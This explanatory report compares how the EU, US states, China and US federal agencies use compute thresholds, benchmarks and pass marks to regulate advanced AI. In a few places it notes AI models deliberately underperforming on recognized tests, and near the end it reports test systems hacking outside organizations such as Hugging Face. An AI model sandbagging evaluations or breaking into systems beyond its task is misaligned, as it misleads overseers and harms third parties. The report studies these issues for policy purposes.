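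An old test can still be useful when a new model does badly on it. If every comparable model solves at least 190 of the 200 tasks and a new one solves 30, the most likely explanations are that it refused the tasks, deliberately underperformed because it recognized the test, or ran in a faulty setup. A rule based only on the pass mark would exempt that model from the extra safeguards required for the others.

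## Why do European and US state laws avoid naming a benchmark?

The EU, California and New York have all passed binding rules on evaluating advanced models without naming a benchmark. The rules set a computing threshold that helps decide which developers must comply, and let each developer choose its own tests and pass marks. This keeps the rules from becoming outdated when a test does, but makes results hard to compare.

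### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. A model falls under these rules if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as multiplications). The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still includes this threshold.

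Developers can estimate the number before training starts. For most language models, it is roughly

training operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Each parameter takes about two operations to process a token and four to learn from it. An invented model with 100 billion parameters would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion.

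Compute serves as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. It is also harder to manipulate than a test score, because a developer can't lower its training compute without changing how it trains the model. The threshold spares most small firms, since the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model that reaches it cost tens of millions of euros.

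But compute doesn't measure what a model has learned. A small model trained on viral genomes could be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. A model can also become more capable by using more compute while it answers, which the threshold doesn't count.

The threshold also becomes less accurate over time, because ordinary models will exceed it as companies spend more on training. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed that the stricter rules would apply to only 5 to 15 developers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

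Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a certain hacking skill halved every year, a skill that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2027, and the presumption might not cover a model that had it.

A single threshold can't solve both problems, because they require opposite corrections. Raising it would keep it limited to the most advanced models, as the Act's definition requires. Lowering it would catch models that are no longer near the frontier but can do as much damage as the most advanced models of 2024 could.

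The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users
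- the number of registered end-users

Test results are therefore one factor among several, and no particular score decides the outcome. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can also argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes it has.

Article 51 lets the Commission change the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. So the EU could give a benchmark legal force without renegotiating the whole Act. The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power.

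### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". When the Act became law in 2024, such protocols hardly existed. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) wrote that there were no standards for the quality of these evaluations, and proposed aiming for qualities including internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) then collected practices that might help with benchmarks, uplift studies and other evaluations.

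The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) centers on the same three qualities in its safety and security chapter. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Other developers have to show compliance in another way.

Appendix 3 of the chapter has the main rules on evaluation. Its glossary gives examples of how a developer might demonstrate each quality:

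- **Internal validity:** using enough test items, keeping them out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions and reading the transcripts
- **External validity:** documenting how the test environment differs from the real world
- **Reproducibility:** giving the AI Office the data and code, or having an independent team repeat the work

The Code also calls for finding the best prompt for each model rather than giving every model the same one. Developers must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. If the risk is an attack by a skilled criminal group, evaluators must work as hard on prompts and tools as that group would. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

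Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for developers that search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find a qualified evaluator. These developers must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception comes closest to a rule based on benchmark scores. A developer can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference. One condition is that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks. The Code doesn't name these benchmarks but requires them to be state of the art, because equal scores on a saturated test would mean little. The developer must also check for other differences that could increase the risk.

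The Code's drafters were evidently willing to set exact numbers, but not for scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers must encrypt stored model weights with at least 256-bit security, and give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code also suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, though that is half the length of Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial. Encryption is a mature field with accepted measures of strength, and the other two numbers are about procedure.

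Developers set the pass marks. For each of the main risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, a developer defines measurable tiers based largely on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer explains why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and adds a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it can use a word such as "moderate" for the estimate.

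### Who decides what "state of the art" means?

The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as best at the time. The legal requirement therefore becomes stricter as methods improve, without anyone amending the text.

If the Code had named Cybench, one of the tests that CAISI has dropped from its main table, developers would still have to run it. Under the actual wording, a developer that used only Cybench today would have trouble claiming that its cyber evaluation was state of the art.

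European law used such open terms long before AI. In 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a nuclear safety law that required precautions in line with the state of science and technology. The court reasoned that rigid safety rules in a statute could hold back both technical progress and public protection.

The developer is the first to decide what the term means in each case, and must be able to justify its choice of methods to the AI Office. The Office can disagree, and the EU's Court of Justice can review any fine. No court seems to have interpreted the term for AI evaluations yet, so a developer can't be sure in advance that its tests are good enough.

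The Office is gradually making some of the Code's terms more specific. At a workshop in July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organizations a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* announced the workshop report in October and noted that the Office's views could change as the field develops. The EU may therefore have an official score for evaluators before it has one for models.

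In January 2027 the Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluations, which give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's for an extended period. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, one aim is to exchange views on the current state of the art. The Office is asking for proposals from people who have done such evaluations, among others, and also wants to hear from developers. This is a sensible way to collect expertise, but it gives companies some influence over the meaning of a standard they have to meet.

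### EU enforcement and standards in December 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The evaluation duties took effect a year earlier for models released on or after 2 August 2025. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those don't resolve its concerns.

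The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluation.

The Office has limited staff to judge the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the work on the Code had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports enforcement and can alert the European Commission to models it thinks should face the stricter rules. The panel recently held its first meeting, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission,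 2026).

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in summer 2026, left the start of enforcement for general-purpose models unchanged. Its main delay was to the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Late technical standards were a major reason for that delay. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, and the work took longer than planned. There is no clear sign of a similar request for general-purpose models. The Act lets developers of those models rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists, so their duties could take effect without one. A law that depends on a finished standard may have to wait for it, which is a practical argument for open wording.

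The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has been studying whether benchmarks could play a larger role. Its work includes the critical review by Eriksson and colleagues, and publications on compute thresholds and on using safety benchmarks to assess systemic risk. The JRC hasn't produced an official set of tests that developers must run.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but wouldn't count as a frontier model in California.

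Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later still uses compute to decide who it covers. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but it can't change them itself.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them, uses outside evaluators and takes national and international standards into account. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,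 in a single incident.

The developer can change its framework, including the thresholds, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. So the law can punish a developer for breaking its own rules but doesn't specify how strict those rules have to be.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also contained a performance standard, which banned releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

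| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Who chooses the tests | Developer, which must meet the state of the art | Developer | Developer |
| Who sets the pass mark | Developer, subject to review by the AI Office | Developer | Developer |
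| Power to order access to a model for testing | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million under EU law, but at most $1 million for a single violation under California law.

### Can developers choose tests that suit them?

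The obvious objection to all three laws is that a developer can choose a test that is likely to make its model look safe. In a hypothetical example, two companies have equally capable models, and both promise extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 60 per cent of their break-in tasks. The first company's model completes 70 per cent of a set of ordinary tasks, while the second's completes 45 per cent of a much harder set. Both companies follow their own frameworks, but only the first has to add the safeguards.

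There is some evidence that the freedom to choose causes problems. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion and that their biological risk evaluations are hard to compare, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. SaferAI's reviewers also gave developers' frameworks low marks, which suggests that companies don't set themselves demanding rules when they are free to choose.

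Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers make important decisions about what counts as safe and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling developers what to choose. In the example above, readers could then see that the second company had used harder tasks, but they would still need another way to decide which set of tasks was better.

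Defenders of these laws can reply that a fixed benchmark would also let a company do the minimum. A developer that passed the official test would have little legal reason to look for dangers the test missed, whereas the Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Published frameworks also commit companies in advance, so a developer can't quietly lower its standards just before a release. And if developers try different methods, governments can learn which ones work before making any compulsory.

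This reply is stronger for the EU than for the two states, because the AI Office receives detailed results, can ask for more samples and can test a model itself. If the second company's tasks were unreasonably hard, the Office could challenge its conclusion. California can fine a company for breaking its promises, which may encourage companies to promise less. A company that commits to "appropriate evaluations" is much less likely to break its framework than one that commits to a particular test and score.

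Even in the EU, open wording only postpones the choice of a pass mark. When the Office judges whether a developer was right to call a risk acceptable, it has to decide for itself which tests and scores are good enough. It will probably do this first in confidential dialogues with individual companies, so outsiders may never learn what score it accepted and be able to criticize it, as they could a benchmark named in a law.

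## What happened where governments did fix a test or a pass mark?

China and the US federal government have gone further than the EU and the American states in fixing tests or pass marks. Chinese officials set a pass mark in 2024 but let each company write the questions. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to build a classified cyber benchmark and choose a threshold for it. In July NIST launched a programme that tests models on hidden data, with no pass mark. Critics of fixed benchmarks mostly worry about public test items combined with a public pass mark. None of these three cases has both, so they are only partial evidence for or against fixed benchmarks.

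### China's pass mark

The Chinese requirements began as a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies that register a generative AI service with the authorities have to assess it against this document and submit a report. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the document sets a clear standard for the security assessment in China's interim rules on generative AI.

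The committee then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but officials use it when they register and test services, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

Both versions have the same minimum numbers for testing.

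| What the company tests | Questions in the bank | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
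| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90 per cent rule applies to the model's raw output, before any filter changes it, so users of the finished service may see fewer bad answers. The two refusal tests balance each other, because a model that refused everything would pass the test on questions it should refuse but fail the one on questions it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics.

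China has fixed a threshold but not a benchmark, because each company writes its own test questions. It must write at least 50 for each of 17 types of risk to do with politics and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can spread the other 870 as it likes.

### What a pass means

With a sample of 1,000 answers, a model passes if no more than 100 contain a listed risk. The table shows how likely models of different quality are to pass, assuming each answer is an independent draw.

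| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 92% | 99% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 88% | 3% |

The sample is large enough to catch most models at least two points below the pass mark. But TC260's 2024 document does not limit how often a company may draw a new sample. A model with a true rate of 89 per cent would have about a 60 per cent chance of passing at least once in five tries.

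The pass mark also applies to the total, so good answers on one risk can make up for bad answers on another. Seven of the risk types, including endangering someone's health and invading their privacy, concern individual rights. In a bank of the minimum size, each of the seven might have 20 questions, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 70 questions on them altogether. A model could answer all of these badly and still score 93 per cent.

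The refusal test wouldn't catch this model, because the test only has to cover politics and discrimination. Even within those topics, just 12 of the 300 questions might cover one type of risk. A model that answered all 12 instead of refusing would still pass if it made no more than three other mistakes.

A bigger weakness is that a company can choose easy questions. Two models that both score 90 per cent may have taken tests of very different difficulty, and neither document requires companies to publish their scores. The Standardization Administration of China also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retest it. The rules for the official bank don't require a company to keep it separate from the one used in training, so contamination could be routine.

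The 2024 document has some safeguards against a careless assessment. A company that doesn't hire an outside assessor needs signatures from its legal representative and from the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the work. If the company fails a requirement, it must explain why and how it plans to comply. Its overall result is then "partially met", which leaves the authorities to decide what to do.

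### How the Chinese test changes, and what it leaves out

China requires companies to update their questions at least once a month and their lists of forbidden keywords at least once a week. The pass marks have stayed the same since February 2024. This division is sensible because questions go out of date much faster than a judgement about how many bad answers are acceptable. Changing the questions has largely kept China from relying on outdated tests, but it also means the results aren't comparable.

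The committee did drop one fixed limit. In 2024 it told companies to take measures such as suspending a user who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, companies set and announce their own limit.

Of the 31 listed risks, eight are about "socialist core values", nine about discrimination, five about commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven about individual rights, and two about the accuracy and usefulness of answers in fields like medicine. None mentions help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A question about weapons could fall under "endangering national security", but a company doesn't have to include one.

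In the 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks, and the warning does not appear in the 2025 standard's main text or list of risks.

A model can pass a test of forbidden content and still be very useful to a hacker. GLM-5.2 refused none of the American centre's ten attack-building tasks. The centre tested weights it had downloaded, rather than Z.ai's service in China, so the result isn't evidence that the company broke the Chinese rules.

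Outsiders know less about how the rules have changed companies' behaviour. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, wrote in its introduction to the Standardization Administration of China text that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given intense competition and rapid model releases in China. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so they probably expected little trouble meeting it.

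### The classified American benchmark

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". The order, as printed in the Federal Register, doesn't give the threshold.

A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The aim is to let organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early. The partners may get the model before the public does, so the government could have access well over a month before a public launch, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release.

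Agencies had 60 days to set this up. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would show the details only to participating companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

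The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also asked for the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record, including the text of the framework and the documents identifying the trusted partners.

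On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, for classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged material such as internal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The framework still appeared to be secret in early December.

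The order may also have reduced what the public learns from other tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration about these reports in June (*CAISI Letter*, Office of Senator Budd). CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between July and September, so any pause evidently didn't cover Chinese open-weight models.

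### Objections to the secret threshold

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. If the benchmark tested the wrong skills, or a setup fault made a model look harmless, the error could last for years.

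Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff experienced in AI and cybersecurity, and restrictions on their outside work keep them financially independent of developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

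This would make the test more reliable, though the assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them. An assessor from a civilian agency or a university could be more willing to tell the NSA that its test was wrong, but might need months to get clearance.

Secrecy could also give large companies an advantage, because those that have read the framework can plan for a review, while small companies that don't know the threshold can't. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also wouldn't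 disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it.

Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The text of the order does not allow that, since it rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing. But a voluntary process can pressure a company that depends on the government's goodwill. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Without the text of the framework, outsiders can't tell how free a developer is to decline.

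The Congressional Research Service is also concerned that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. Even a successful programme would make federal systems a target for attackers, because they would hold sensitive details about many advanced models.

Very little is known about the effect so far. Protect Democracy told the court in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that new models were already going through the review, but nobody has published a result that would let outsiders judge whether the threshold is in the right place. In October, two senators from different parties, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, urged the administration to adopt federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around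 AI safety, security*).

### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep the test items secret. A realistic cyber benchmark may include working attacks or flaws that software companies haven't fixed, and publishing these would help criminals. Developers could also train a model to do badly on published tasks to keep it below the threshold.

There is less reason to hide the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold could aim for a score just below it, but secrecy only delays this. Suppose a company runs its own hacking test, on which one version of its model scores 40 and a later version scores 72. If the NSA designates only the later version, the company knows the threshold is roughly between those two scores. It could narrow the range from 32 points to 4 by submitting three more versions, each scoring in the middle of the remaining range. The NSA could limit the number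 of submissions, but then developers would have less chance to find out early that a model needs extra care.

Hiding the procedure is the hardest to justify. The participating companies already know it, and the government could explain how it chooses partners or handles disagreements without revealing any tasks. Some of the seven pages may really be classified, but it is hard to believe that none of the 60 pages contains a paragraph the government could safely release.

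A classified benchmark is easier to update than a law or an international standard. Under the order, agencies must "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, so they can replace a saturated test without consulting a committee or waiting for a vote. But they can also move the threshold without telling anyone, so two models with the same ability could receive different treatment a few months apart.

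### NIST's blind tests

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) hides its test data but makes much more of the process public. NIST (2026) announced the programme on 27 July, and the evaluation period was due to start in August (NIST, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*).

Organizations can take part by providing data or models. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the data in an isolated environment. NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that isn't secret. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules.

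In each of the first three tasks, the model receives text and an image and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives these details:

| Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret images used to control quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Help check variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognize public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

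The detection cost function gives different weights to missed events and false alarms. Its usual form is

cost = C₁ × m × s + C₂ × f × (1 − s)

where C₁ is the cost of missing an event, m is the share of events the model misses, and s is the share of images that show an event. C₂ is the cost of a false alarm, and f is the share of ordinary images that set one off.

In an invented example, 1 per cent of images show an event. Model A misses 10 per cent of events and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary images. Model B misses 20 per cent of events but raises false alarms on only 1 per cent of ordinary images. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss, A has the lower average penalty per image, at 0.15 to B's 0.21. If the penalty for a miss is only 10, B has the lower average, at 0.03 to A's 0.06. Someone therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before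 the test can rank the models. Most safety benchmarks count all failures equally, which avoids this decision.

At launch, NIST had results for only one model, an open-source model from autumn 2025 that it listed only as "Example Model 1". It plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, scores and their uncertainty, and to issue a summary report at least once a year. In the first of four phases, it will accept only a few more tests and models. NIST (2026) hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but it hasn't set dates for the later phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many organizations take part.

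None of the first three tasks measures whether a model is dangerous. Kelley described the programme as focused on AI safety, but NIST presents it as a way to measure the state of the art and help developers understand how well their models perform. The public safety task tests whether a model could help emergency workers. A model that missed fires would be a risk to anyone who relied on it, but the task doesn't test whether a model could help someone start a fire.

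NIST also sets no pass mark and doesn't endorse the models it tests. It warns in its *FAQs* that models may not perform similarly on new data and tasks, because the programme has so few tests. That caution would also apply to a blind test of dangerous capabilities.

The programme is still useful evidence that a government body can organize blind tests. NIST intends to add harder tasks as models improve, and each dataset has a version number so users can tell which test produced a score. A future test of hacking or biology could use much the same arrangement, though NIST would need stricter security for the data.

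### What public, secret and blind tests protect against

Tests differ in what they hide and from whom. Everyone can see the items in a public test. In a fully secret test, the government hides the items, the threshold and most of the results. A blind test like NIST's hides the items but not the task, the scoring method or the scores. China's arrangement is almost the reverse of a blind test, because the developer can see the questions but the public can't. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each kind of test protects against common problems.

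| Problem | Public test | Secret test | Blind test | Company's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train on the items | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Developers aim just below a threshold | Weak | Moderate | Weak if the threshold is public | Weak |
| Criminals learn from the items | Weak | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Errors in the items go unnoticed | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
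| The tester favours a company | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak |

If a hidden dataset leaked without anyone noticing, a few developers could train on it while everyone else still trusted the scores. For AITE, the organization that provides the data has to keep it from model developers for as long as NIST uses the test. A public test is easier to manage in this respect because everyone knows that models may have seen it.

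Hiding the test items also doesn't improve them. The Princeton researchers could correct the errors in τ-bench because they could inspect its answers. If the NSA's benchmark has similar errors, only people with the right clearance can find them. Liu's proposal for outside assessors would give more people with clearance a reason to look, without giving the tasks to developers or criminals.

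## What is the case for fixing benchmarks now?

Supporters of fixing benchmarks soon argue that a common test, even a flawed one, is better than a different test at every company, and that developers will keep choosing the tests until governments do. Some add that a rule can include a plan for replacing the test it sets.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores at which a model counts as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass it to enter the US market. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, reported that Hassabis hoped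 to launch the body by the end of the year.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also want outside testing before release and a body that sets standards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Large developers may have mixed motives, since they can afford such tests and expect to help write them.

### Claims that nobody can compare

Outsiders can rarely check one company's results against another's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported scores, these differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent limit in about half the cases. Of all the results, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test.

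A common test would score every model on the same tasks and let outsiders repeat the test, although two teams can still get different scores from the same items. It would also help with enforcement, because an official could rerun a named test and show that a company had misreported its score. The same official would struggle to disprove a claim like "our model gives attackers no meaningful help".

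In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) wants the American testing centre he helped set up to release a public set of evaluations alongside the classified cyber benchmark. Federal agencies could then require suppliers to show which properties they had checked, how, and with what uncertainty. He bases this proposal on FIPS 140, the federal standard for encryption modules. NIST has validated products against it since 1995, and Taylor credits federal purchasing with building the market for trustworthy modules.

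Publishing a test also shows people what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this decades ago, because the algorithms that protect federal systems are public. But a cipher is safe to publish because its key stays secret, and a test's items are more like the key. The comparison is a good argument for publishing methods and scores, but not the items.

Some proposals for common tests concern the military. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon run its own tests instead of relying on vendors. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* suggests that internationally accepted benchmarks could build confidence between countries. Rival governments would have little reason to trust each other's private tests.

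### Who chooses while governments wait

*Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) says that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny. These companies also have reasons to keep using a test after it has stopped being useful. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) points out that flawed or outdated tests often inflate scores, and that changing tests can invalidate a company's earlier claims.

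The choice of test influences research as well as publicity. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that benchmark design determines what researchers can recognize as progress and which directions they can pursue. If that is right, a company that picks the tests for dangerous abilities also influences which dangers people study.

But fixing a benchmark early doesn't necessarily take the choice away from developers. Taylor objects that the body Hassabis proposes, which would get most of its money from industry, "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Hassabis wants it to consult the leading developers on its first tests and build its own hidden tests later. A government that quickly adopted the first set would give legal force to tests that the companies had helped to write. So this argument favours an early test only if an independent body owns it.

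### Waiting for a science that may never be ready

People who don't want a rule can always ask for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who, in a 1965 debate about tobacco, told Congress to do nothing without "reasonably positive evidence". It also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the histories of the tobacco and energy industries to argue that governments should make use of a technology's early period.

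Waiting can also keep evidence scarce. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues therefore expect developers to suppress such records unless a law requires them.

The comparison with tobacco doesn't fit everyone who wants to wait. NIST, for example, sells no models and has explained publicly why it thinks some subjects aren't ready. Casper and colleagues don't ask for a fixed benchmark either.

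Some proponents of acting now distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how developers work. They accept that limited scientific evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less.

By this definition, a requirement to run 200 official break-in tasks and report the score is a process rule, even though it fixes a benchmark. A ban on releasing any model that solves more than 60 of those tasks is a substantive rule. The argument that the science isn't ready therefore supports fixing the tasks well before fixing the pass mark.

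### The incidents of summer 2026

Taylor bases much of his case on events in the summer of 2026, when systems developed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organizations during testing. In the best-known incident, a system using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

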